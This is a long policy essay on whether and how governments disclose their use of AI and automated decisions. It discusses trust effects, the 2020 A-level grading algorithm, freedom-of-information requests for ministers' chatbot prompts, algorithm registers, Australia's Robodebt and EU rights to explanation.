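Suppose disclosing its use of AI would lower trust in the ministry by 16 points, and being found out after staying silent would lower it by 24. Silence then preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. The 24-point figure is invented, but few ministries are that likely to be exposed. Outsiders have only occasionally obtained officials' prompts. Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds* reports that 75% of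 1,000 British adults couldn't name any way the government uses AI. Appian, a software company that sells automation, commissioned the survey.

When disclosure is voluntary, a ministry that admits using AI loses trust that it could have kept by staying silent. The public may also wrongly conclude that it is less trustworthy than a ministry that uses AI just as much without saying so.

This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure. Schilke and Reimann found the penalty for mandatory disclosure too, but a mandate applies it to every institution that uses AI. If the authorities enforce the rule, residents can also infer that an institution that reports no AI use didn't use any.

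A compulsory disclosure rule could push officials towards private accounts, or deter a ministry from using a tool that would have improved its decisions. A rule that required only a label would reduce residents' trust without giving them anything to check. Focus groups covered in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* wanted fuller disclosure of substantive uses than a label provides.

The penalty may also fade as AI use becomes normal. LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026), a survey of 3,001 professional employees, found that 48% worried about being judged for not using AI enough, while 20% worried about being judged for using it. But people who expect colleagues to use AI for reports may still object when a ministry uses it to choose a hospital.

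### What people want to know about government AI

Surveys show that the public is divided about government AI and wants to know more about it. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, December 2025) reported that 40% of British adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and did not want the public sector to use it. The polling company Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 people for the innovation charity Nesta.

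A newer British survey from the software company Pega found that the public wanted more insight into how governments use AI and make decisions with it (Hale, *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know*, TechRadar, November 2026).

BCG's *Citizens Around the World Are Ready for AI-Powered Public Services* (2026) is the consultancy's own account of a survey in 44 countries. Nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted human oversight of public services that use AI, especially for complex or consequential decisions. BCG says that trust grows when people can see safeguards such as human review, public reports on the AI's performance and independent audits. None of these requires citizens to read a model's reasoning. They resemble O'Neill's proposal that institutions answer to informed judges, but they also let the public see this happening.

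Pega and BCG both sell services to governments, and it takes no effort for a respondent to say they want more information. O'Neill's doubts about polls apply to these polls too, since many people who ask for information may never read it. Those people can still reasonably want records to be public, because someone else might read them.

The public's wish for human oversight also gives institutions a reason to play down the AI's role. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020), which found that people considered AI decisions more legitimate when the AI supported a human than when it replaced one. An institution can earn that legitimacy by giving officials real authority to overrule the model, but it can also claim it just by calling the model a "support tool".

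### When trust ought to fall

If people respond sensibly to what they learn, transparency can build trust only in some institutions. Suppose 60% of residents trust each of a ministry's decisions, whether or not it is sound. The ministry could publish a polished explanation of every decision, or it could publish records that people can check. The results might be as follows, using invented figures.

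| What the ministry publishes | Trust in sound decisions | Trust in unsound decisions | Average if half are sound | Average if 90% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Polished explanations | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Records people can check | 70% | 30% | 50% | 66% |

The polished explanations produce the most trust but leave residents no better at telling good decisions from bad ones. The records raise average trust only if more than three-quarters of the ministry's decisions are sound. If fewer are sound, the records lower trust, as they should. The polished explanations would rank first in an experiment that measured only the level of trust, which is a reason for caution about most of the results above.

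It can be hard to tell whether a fall in trust is justified. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Claimants may well lose confidence when they learn that most reviews find no error. But whether the selection is poor depends on how many errors random checks would find. It is about four times better than chance if 5% of all claims contain errors, but barely better than chance if 20% do.

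The lab also says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside Britain. If those groups' claims did not contain more errors than other people's, anyone who learned of the disparity would be right to trust the tools less, however clearly the department explained them.

A loss of trust caused only by the word "AI" is harder to judge. Students may expect a professor to read their essays, and can feel let down even if the AI grades accurately. Residents who learn that the ministry used a language model have some reason to be warier, because the model's answer may have depended on how an official worded the prompt. If good tests showed that the model made fewer mistakes than the ministry's analysts, residents would be wrong to lose confidence in its accuracy, but they could still object that they had elected people to make the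 decision.

Trust can also rise in one respect and fall in another. The ministry's fuller disclosure revealed the narrow margin that the minister's memo had left out. Residents who read the disclosure should be less sure that Riverside is the right department to close, but they have some reason to think the ministry is more honest. A pollster who asked only whether they trusted the ministry might record no change.

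## Who gains power when an AI-assisted decision is explained?

An explanation changes what people can do as well as what they believe. Residents who learn how narrow the margin was can use that fact to oppose the closure, whether or not they trust the ministry more for publishing it. But an explanation can also strengthen whoever supplies it. Pamuk, of the University of Oxford, argues in *Beyond Transparency* that two prominent ways of explaining machine-made decisions do this, one by making people more dependent on the state and the other by making them more dependent on experts.

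### Learning how to comply

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Suppose an immigration office requires applicants for a residence permit to score 25 points. They get one point for every £1,000 of savings and two for each month of the year they spend in the country, and lose eight for each dependant. A woman with £10,000, eight months' residence and one child scores 10 + 16 − 8 = 18. She would have got the permit with £7,000 more in savings, four more months of residence, or no child.

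Software can find counterfactuals by changing the inputs and running the model again. The office can therefore supply them without revealing its formula, even when nobody understands how the model works. Defenders argue that counterfactuals give people more control over their lives, because someone who knows how to reverse a refusal can make plans.

Pamuk agrees that the applicant gains something. But the applicant has to take the advice on authority, because it gives her no way to judge whether the rule is sensible. She never learns that having one child counts against her as much as an £8,000 shortfall in savings, which she might want to dispute. The office also chooses which change to tell her about. If it mentions only residence, she may give up a job abroad when she could have saved the money instead. Choosing the "smallest" change doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide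 whether £7,000 in savings is a smaller change than four months of residence.

The stakes are higher in child protection. If a program rates a child as at high risk, the parents might hear that they could keep the child by stopping drinking or moving house. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Their compliance would also make the program's predictions more accurate, which would make the program harder to reform. Social workers give similar advice, but Pamuk points out that parents can argue with a social worker.

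Her clearest example is an American policy called "Catch and Revoke". In March 2025 the State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and revoke their visas if it found any. Suppose the department told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases. Other students would learn which phrases to avoid, but nothing about how officials had defined support for terrorism. They would probably say less about politics in general.

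This objection is strongest for counterfactuals about people's own conduct. If the ministry announced that Riverside would have stayed open with more than 4,200 serious cases a year, hospital managers would mainly learn to classify more cases as serious. But the ministry could also announce what average journey time to the next hospital would have kept Riverside open. That counterfactual concerns one of the ministry's own assumptions, which residents can challenge by timing the journey.

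Some counterfactuals, such as "You would have got the permit if you were a man," give applicants nothing they can act on but are strong evidence of discrimination. Developers who look only for changes that applicants can make will leave out the answers that campaigners most need.

### Documents that only specialists can read

A government could disclose how an AI model works, including its design, its inputs and an estimate of how much each input contributed to the result. For complex models, the estimate often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The second model is never an exact copy, and the people who build it decide which parts of the original to represent closely.

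Pamuk argues that disclosing an AI system's technical documents gives the public too much information, because they are full of variables and calculations that correspond to nothing familiar, and too little explanation for a layperson to interpret them. Expert intermediaries then have to select, translate and simplify the information. Officials often don't understand the systems they use either, so they hire outside experts, often from the company that built the system. Those experts gain power over both officials and the public. They can leave out whatever embarrasses them, and they make moral judgements during technical work, such as when they decide what counts as bias.

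Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about a program that scores the risk of mistreatment for children reported to its screening centre. It published much of its data, explained its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The designers reported that the program had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, though staff had reduced their effect by mistrusting the scores. Another critic argued that the program discriminated against the poor. Pamuk complains that this remained a dispute among academics and that county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum that reached the families affected. Still, the critics could hardly have made their case so well if the county had kept its records secret.

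In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) are more worried about explanations that replace disclosure. They distinguish releasing documents from describing their contents. Writing about a draft of the European Union's AI Act, they argued that lawmakers were coming to treat description as transparency. The software provider then decides what outsiders learn, and nobody can check its account. A vendor's summary of the reasoning behind the Riverside recommendation has this weakness.

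Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims, and it disproportionately flagged people from migrant backgrounds. When families challenged the decisions, officials told them they could not see the inputs. Some reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Many parents would be dissatisfied to hear that a program rated their child high-risk because of their postcode. This might be a correct causal explanation, but it doesn't justify the rating by any norm or goal. Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials could justify, and the table applies them to the hospital closure.

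| What officials could justify | A question about Riverside |
|---|---|
| The individual outcome | Why Riverside and not Hillcrest? |
| The decision rule | Did the ministry weigh the same factors in the same way for all three hospitals? |
| The goal the system optimises | Why does "least harm" cover only serious cases? |
| The training, and how well it worked | What evidence is there that the model gives good advice on closures? |
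| The effects on society | Which groups of patients lose out, and do the same groups lose every time? |

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure mostly concern the outcome and the rule. Pamuk wants public justification to focus on the goal, the training and the effects, because people made those choices and can defend them in ordinary language. An official can say how many needless investigations of families she would accept to protect one more child, even if nobody can explain why a neural network gave a postcode so much weight. For the visa policy, officials would have to say whose posts they used to train the tool, and how they weighed a wrongly revoked visa against a missed sympathiser.

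Somebody also has to decide whether a justification is good enough. Reuben Binns argued in 2018 that it should appeal to values nobody can reasonably reject, an approach philosophers call public reason. Pamuk objects that this gives citizens too passive a role, since philosophers could settle the matter without them. She would let a government appeal to its own party's values, as long as opponents can question officials in hearings, protest against their choices and force them out. But foreign students can't vote, so under her approach a government might satisfy most of its voters with a visa policy that treats those students badly. Binns's standard protects them better, at least in theory, though Pamuk would also keep the courts for violations of rights.

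The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think that demands for intuitive reasons go too far. In 2019 they wrote that an intuitive link between a program's inputs and its decision is "not at all required" in administrative decisions that use algorithms. Pamuk accepts that this may be right under existing law, but replies that a new algorithm resembles a new budget or welfare rule because it creates winners and losers. People expect to argue politically about such policies, even legal ones.

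The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A program might be more accurate because it found a pattern nobody had expected, and a demand for intuitive reasons could rule out such a program. Pamuk's proposal would allow it if officials could defend its purpose, record and effects.

### Experts who work for the public

Few citizens read government budgets or bridge inspections. They rely on journalists, opposition parties and auditors to read them and raise the alarm, and they could rely on the same groups to scrutinize AI. Busuioc and colleagues call such groups "fire alarms" and argue that secrecy prevents them from doing this work. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues that complex disclosures often achieve little unless civil society groups explain them to the public.

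Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, also observes that people reasonably defer to doctors and engineers whose reasoning they couldn't follow without years of training. She argues that it may be ethical to use opaque AI in a similar way, if people can establish by other means that it is trustworthy. For doctors, those means include licensing and second opinions.

Pamuk's concern is most serious when one company builds a system, interprets it and advises the officials who oversee it. It is less serious when experts compete, because one can expose what another leaves out.

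### England's A-level grades in 2020

Both sides can find support in the case of England's A-levels, the exams school leavers need for university. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to oversee replacement grades, distributed much as in earlier years. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked students within each subject. Ofqual's algorithm predicted each school's spread of grades mainly from its past results, adjusted for students' earlier exam results, and used the ranking to decide who got which grade. Pamuk notes that this was not machine learning. Anyone with the formula could follow it, so the case is little evidence about neural networks.

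Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, described the logic to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, in a normal year about 200 of them would do badly on the day and get a B. The algorithm in effect chose those 200 in advance. The total number of As would be about right, but each of the 200 could correctly say that they would probably have got one.

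Ofqual published its method in stages. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor says 89% of consultation respondents agreed with the proposed aims. On 21 July Ofqual described the method in more detail and presented it to about 150 people. Three days before the results, the think tank HEPI told readers in *A-Levels 2020* (2020) that small groups of students would get the grades their teachers had proposed. But Ofqual withheld the algebra and its definition of a small group until results day. In a letter to MPs, Ofqual (2020) explained that publishing the complete method might reveal results early or lead students to believe wrongly that they knew their grades.

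Outside experts had tried to examine the model. According to *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* (Halfon, 2020), the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) offered help in April but could not agree terms with Ofqual, which had concerns about confidentiality. In July, the education committee, chaired by Robert Halfon, asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Ofqual refused, and the official statistics watchdog supported the delay. Ofqual had ten external advisers, one of whom sat on an RSS education group, but they gave their advice in private, so the public couldn't learn from it.

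When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% were lower than teachers had proposed. *The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35.6% were lower by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three. Private schools' share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, according to Ofqual's own analysis, cited in *A level results 2020 private schools see biggest boost in top grades* (Carr, 2020).

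The small-group rule helped produce this pattern. Private schools have more small classes, and these kept their teachers' grades, which were often generous. Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported the next day that Ofqual had not considered this advantage. Taylor later wrote that Ofqual had known about it but found no solution.

### What the public understood

Many people concluded that the algorithm favoured the privileged. The Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the affair, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, calls this perception a key cause of the anger. It also reports that the regulators' analyses found no widening of the gaps between groups of students.

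MPs had figures that seemed to show the opposite. At grade C and above, the algorithm had reduced poorer students' results by 10.42% and richer students' results by 8.34%, compared with their teachers' proposals. Ofqual replied that final grades were what mattered, and that differences between groups had changed no more than in earlier years. Both claims can be true if teachers had overestimated poorer students more than richer ones.

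The government soon replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' grades, unless the algorithm's were higher. Private schools kept their advantage. Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn* (2020) reports that their share of top grades rose 16.6 percentage points from 2019, to 60.9%, while state schools' share rose 12.7 points, to 35.7%. The gap grew from 21.3 points to 25.2, although state schools gained more proportionally, with their share rising by over half and private schools' by over a third. People who understood that small classes had helped private schools could easily have missed that the teachers' grades would help those schools too.

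The public was also divided about whom to blame. Heaton and colleagues analysed 18,239 tweets and found that users blamed the algorithm, the government and Ofqual. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Twitter users don't represent the whole public, but this spread of blame fits poorly with Pamuk's claim that the affair established a clear chain of responsibility. Ofqual's chief regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their posts. Williamson, who had decided on the policy, was still education secretary in November.

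### What reversed the decision

Scotland had already added to the pressure by abandoning its calculated grades on 11 August, as Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* recounts. International Business Times' *Angry pupils challenge UK govt over virus-hit exams* reports that more than 250,000 people signed a petition. Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020) reports that on 14 August lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old student, sent the first formal letter towards a court case. Students planned protests, and many MPs were uneasy.

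The immediate cause was a failed compromise. Shortly before results day, the government had promised that students could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual withdrew the rules within hours. Taylor told MPs that the appeals would in effect have given 85% to 90% of candidates their teachers' grades, while a small number missed out and others waited too long for their university places. On Sunday Ofqual decided to use teachers' grades for everyone, and announced this the next day.

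Pamuk gives much of the credit to the government's justifications of the system. She says officials explained which types of school had lost and how the wish to limit grade inflation had shaped the design, which let people trace the results to particular choices. The anger about private schools fits her account. But Ofqual's leaders declined interviews after the results and referred journalists to the education department. Much of the public case against the system came from journalists, campaigners and MPs who used Ofqual's figures, which supports the defenders of intermediaries.

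The timing also fits poorly with Pamuk's account. Ofqual had stated its goal months before students received their grades, and most people who responded to the consultation approved. The anger came when students saw their own grades. Taylor concluded that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall and change their minds when it affects them, and that a better algorithm would not have helped much. He had an interest in saying so, because Ofqual had designed the algorithm. But all four parts of the United Kingdom tried different versions of the policy and abandoned them, which supports his conclusion.

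The individual outcome therefore deserves more attention than Pamuk gives it. Describing the effects on society doesn't answer a student who wants to know why she is among the 200, and Ofqual had no answer that she was likely to accept. A counterfactual might have helped her object. A strong student at a school with weak past results could have learned that the same record at a more successful school would have earned an A. She couldn't have acted on this information, but she could have shown it to her MP. But no student could have discovered the pattern across private and state schools from her own grades.

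Earlier disclosure might have prevented some of this. Halfon reports that the final model's predictions were right only about 60% of the time, averaged across subjects, and argues that tougher outside testing would at least have exposed the problems sooner. Ofqual reasonably feared revealing results early, but it could have published the accuracy figures without letting any school work out its grades.

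Pamuk also uses the case to show that a system can be lawful and still unacceptable. She says the algorithm violated no legal rules. No court ruled on the students' challenge, because the government gave way first.

### Asking people beforehand

The A-level consultation shows that asking the public about aims isn't enough. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that where regulators tested public acceptance, they focused on how they would calculate grades rather than on what would happen to individuals. A citizens' jury can go further, because a small group chosen to resemble the population spends several days hearing experts and discussing concrete cases.

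Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500. The organisers matched them to the population of England by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. In four scenarios, jurors chose between a system that explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts, one that explained them partly and was as accurate as the experts, and one that gave no explanation but was more accurate than the experts.

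| Scenario | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors cared most about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you have won. Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment, because jurors doubted that a job has one best candidate. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and the lasting effects of a wrong decision. Seventeen of the 36 jurors thought it very important for a person to receive an explanation in criminal justice, while one thought so for kidney matching.

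Jurors also wanted explanations so that rejected applicants and offenders could learn how to improve their prospects. Counterfactuals offer something close to this, so at least some members of the public value the kind of help that Pamuk distrusts.

The results depend partly on how the organisers set up the choice. They picked accuracy levels that would make the trade-off clear, although a simple, explainable model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker. In the other scenarios, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters, but not from people it would judge. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split their votes evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one.

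These juries met before chatbots could give people a fluent explanation for almost anything. A jury today would also have to consider an accurate system whose explanations may be false. The jurors chose between finished systems, so they had no say in the systems' aims or assumptions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that companies can co-opt public participation, and that experts can capture a deliberative body unless it hears from competing experts.

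### What this means for Riverside

The ministry shouldn't use the medical votes to justify keeping its reasons to itself. Unlike a stroke diagnosis, which is right or wrong, a judgment that closing a hospital department does the "least harm" depends on whose harm counts. In that respect, it is more like recruitment, where jurors saw no single right answer.

Before anyone runs the model, the ministry could convene a jury from all three hospitals' areas and ask whether minor cases should count. It should show jurors what each answer would mean for particular neighbourhoods, because people may approve of "least harm to patients" but object when they see it would close their own department. The jury should hear from experts chosen by the rival campaigns as well as from the vendor. The vendor can explain how the model ranks hospitals, but the minister should have to explain in public why minor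 cases, such as a broken wrist in Riverside, aren't counted.

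## What must already be disclosed, and is it?

If the minister won't explain publicly why broken wrists don't count, Riverside's residents will have to find out what the law lets them demand. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask public bodies for records, some governments list the algorithms they use, and data-protection laws give people rights when a computer makes decisions about them. Most of these rules concern tools or decisions about individuals, so they fit poorly when an official asks a chatbot which hospital department to close.

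### Asking for the prompts

The release of British technology secretary Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts depended on how the request was worded. In January 2025 someone asked for his account's full history, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld it (*Response*, 2025). That same day, the department received a narrower request for only the prompts and replies Kyle had made as secretary of state. It released them a month later.

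The release includes ChatGPT's answers. When Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including a lack of government support, and suggested grants and training programmes. This is policy advice to the minister responsible for AI. Readers can see it in full, but the release omits the date of the conversation, the model version and any sources for the ten reasons.

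Two wider requests yielded much less information. One asked for ChatGPT conversations by any minister in the department, and the department replied that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. The request didn't ask about other chatbots, so the answer didn't cover them. The second request included other chatbots and every minister in the government. The department refused it because the search would take more than 24 hours of work, which at the official rate exceeds a £600 limit. It suggested naming a chatbot, a minister and a range of dates. The refusal is understandable because the request was very broad, but someone trying to find out which ministers consult chatbots wouldn't know which minister to name.

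The law is fairly clear. Under *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, people can request text that public staff generate with AI for work, as well as the prompts. If the tool keeps past conversations, the public body must search it. The body can't withhold an AI's answer just because it is wrong. If the health ministry were British, a resident could ask for the Riverside prompt and all seven replies.

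She would get them only if they still existed. The law covers recorded information, and the ICO's instruction to search applies to tools that save conversations. Destroying a record to block a request is a crime in Britain, but an official who uses a chatbot that doesn't save conversations hasn't destroyed a record. The ICO tells public bodies to move official AI material into their own filing systems, which would solve the problem if staff did it every time.

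Residents may also use AI to write their requests. The ICO says these requests are often long and repetitive, and sometimes cite cases that don't exist. They are still valid, but a public body may consider refusing them if a group uses AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. A Riverside campaign would do better to send one short request.

### Reasons for refusing

Thomas Elsbury runs a business specialising in tax relief for companies' research. He had seen letters from HMRC, the British tax authority, with American spellings, em dashes and statements that didn't fit the facts, and suspected that officials were using a language model. In December 2023 he asked how the team that checks claims for this relief used such models and how it protected the confidential research that companies have to describe.

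According to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, because doing so could harm tax collection. In September 2024 HMRC said it should instead have refused to confirm or deny that it held anything. The Information Commissioner accepted this on the grounds that uncertainty deters fraudsters.

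In August 2025 the tribunal overruled the Commissioner. It compared HMRC's change of position to forcing a genie back into its bottle, and found no evidence that a yes or no answer would help anyone commit fraud. It also gave weight to the harm caused by secrecy, since honest companies that distrusted HMRC's letters were abandoning their claims. The letters are weak evidence of AI use, because people also use em dashes and get facts wrong. But the Commissioner neither attended the hearing nor disputed Elsbury's evidence, and the tribunal accepted it.

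HMRC's worry is a version of the gaming argument. Cofone argues that this defence works only if people can easily change what the disclosure reveals without becoming more deserving. A list of phrases that trigger an investigation might meet that test. A fraudster who learns only that officials use a language model has nothing obvious to change.

After almost 20 months, Elsbury had won a limited victory. Unless there was an appeal, HMRC had 35 working days to say whether it held the information and then either supply it or refuse again. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) notes that HMRC could refuse by citing another exemption. HMRC's new answer might therefore be no better than the one it gave Elsbury in the first month.

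Policy advice has its own exemption, as the case of two AI tools for asylum claims shows. One summarises interviews with applicants and the other searches information about their home countries. The government did disclose some information about how well they worked. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) summarised the pilots, and a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* reported that specialists had removed 9% of the interview summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. 23% of the people who used the remaining summaries were not fully confident in them. The campaign group Foxglove also obtained official documents about the trial through a freedom-of-information request, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

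Another person who asked about the evaluation received nothing. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (June 2026), the Commissioner agreed that the Home Office could withhold the information because it concerned the making of government policy and because someone had supplied it in confidence.

The policy exemption exists so that officials can discuss options frankly. That is a good reason to withhold a memo on whether to adopt a tool, but a weaker reason to withhold a count of the tool's mistakes. The exemption also makes things harder for the Riverside residents, because a prompt asking which department to close is plainly part of making policy. The ministry would have to weigh the public interest before refusing, and under British law the exemption stops covering background statistics once the government has taken the decision. Residents would therefore have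 a good chance of getting the admission figures, but would be less likely to get the model's argument for closing Riverside.

### Lists that institutions write themselves

Residents wouldn't have to guess what to ask for if governments published lists of their AI tools. Britain has had a standard form for this, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, since November 2021. Public bodies use it to describe how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions.

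For several years, public bodies hardly used the form. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government* mentions only two more records in 2024 before Kyle admitted to the *Guardian* that November that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough. By then the government had announced that central departments would have to use the form, and the number of records rose. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 36 new records over a few months, including one for a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, gives a total of 125 by spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136, from 73 public bodies.

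The register of algorithmic tools is less complete than the officials who run it say in Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. They report that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified, which gives "a full picture" of central government. But the target covered tools identified by March 2025, so it didn't require records for anything departments adopted later. It also left out the separate public agencies that carry out much of the government's work. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions for information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process.

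Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* cites a count of about 1,500 public AI contracts worth £3.35 billion. Many of those contracts may have nothing to do with decisions about the public, so dividing 136 by 1,500 would not give a compliance rate. But outsiders have no better figure to compare the register with, and the register looks the same whether a department has left out a tool or doesn't have one.

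Buying AI from contractors makes this worse. mySociety's *Our transparency rules need to adapt to the rise of AI* (2025) notes that central and local government often get AI through outside suppliers, and recommends updating transparency rules to account for this. Even a perfect register would describe the tools rather than how officials use them in particular cases. A record for the health ministry's chatbot could show that staff use it to analyse options without showing that one of them had asked it about Riverside.

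### Australia after Robodebt

Australia has a strong reason to want better rules. From 2015 its government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The scheme relied on averaging people's income. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the scheme would treat her as having earned that much while on benefits and tell her to repay money she had been entitled to.

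Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 450,000 people were wrongly assessed as owing money. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, says the scheme contributed to self-harm in some cases and that fixing it cost taxpayers about A$2 billion.

A Royal Commission found in 2023 that Robodebt was unlawful. It recommended that departments' websites explain in plain language where they use automated decisions, that people have a clear way to get a decision reviewed, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Robodebt needed no AI, and its income averaging was simple enough for anyone to criticise once they knew about it. Critics were doing so by early 2017, but the averaging continued until late 2019.

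In October 2025, to check agencies' progress on disclosure, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner identified 23 with legal authority to automate decisions and searched their websites as a member of the public might. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, came out in January 2026.

| What the agency's published information contained | Agencies |
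|---|---|
| A statement that it automates decisions | 4 |
| A reference to automation, without confirming that it uses it | 9 |
| No mention of automated decisions | 10 |
| A published policy on automated decisions | 0 |

The 19 agencies that disclosed nothing definite were not necessarily hiding anything, since an agency may have authority to automate without using it. The OAIC found outside evidence of automation at two of them, though the report's table lists three. Even the four agencies that disclosed using automation, including the tax office and the main welfare agency, did not clearly explain how they used it.

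One agency stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight. The OAIC found from other documents that the agency automatically calculated the fees that businesses pay through its online portal. The reassurance may have been true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but businesses reading it would have learned nothing about the program that set their fees.

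Since February 2025, another Australian rule has required agencies to publish statements about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find or uninformative.

The OAIC responded to its own findings by adding a section on automated decisions to its guidelines in July 2026, according to its *ICON alert edition 30*. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require organisations to say in their privacy policies whether they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. People still won't be able to learn from these policies whether a particular decision about them was automated.

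The larger reform is moving more slowly. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government made a framework for automated decisions one of its five AI safety priorities. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require agencies to explain automated decisions to the people affected and would generally stop them automating discretionary decisions, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support it. In November the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, called for compulsory audits and a public register. The government had still not said when it would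 publish a draft of its own framework, according to a Vietnamese news report, Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", or decisions that call for judgement, about disability support. UTS is baffled that the government would allow this with so few safeguards.

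### Rights that depend on who decided

European Union law gives individuals more. Under its data-protection rules, anyone subject to a significant, fully automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer failed an automated credit check.

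The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The company might satisfy the court by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, but this is a counterfactual explanation, which Pamuk distrusts.

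The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that claims a secret must give the disputed information to a court or the data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A member state can't pass a law that always favours the company.

These rights apply only where a computer makes the decision, which gives institutions a reason to keep a person nominally in charge. The court partly closed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Similarly, the main safeguards in British law apply when no human is meaningfully involved in a decision. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that officials can't use the interview-summary tool to decide an asylum claim, because it is only an aid. If so, an applicant whose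 interview the tool summarised badly falls outside those safeguards. EIN, an immigration-law website, reports a legal opinion that disputes the minister's reassurance. Both asylum tools write new text for the official to consider, so they affect what the official knows about the case.

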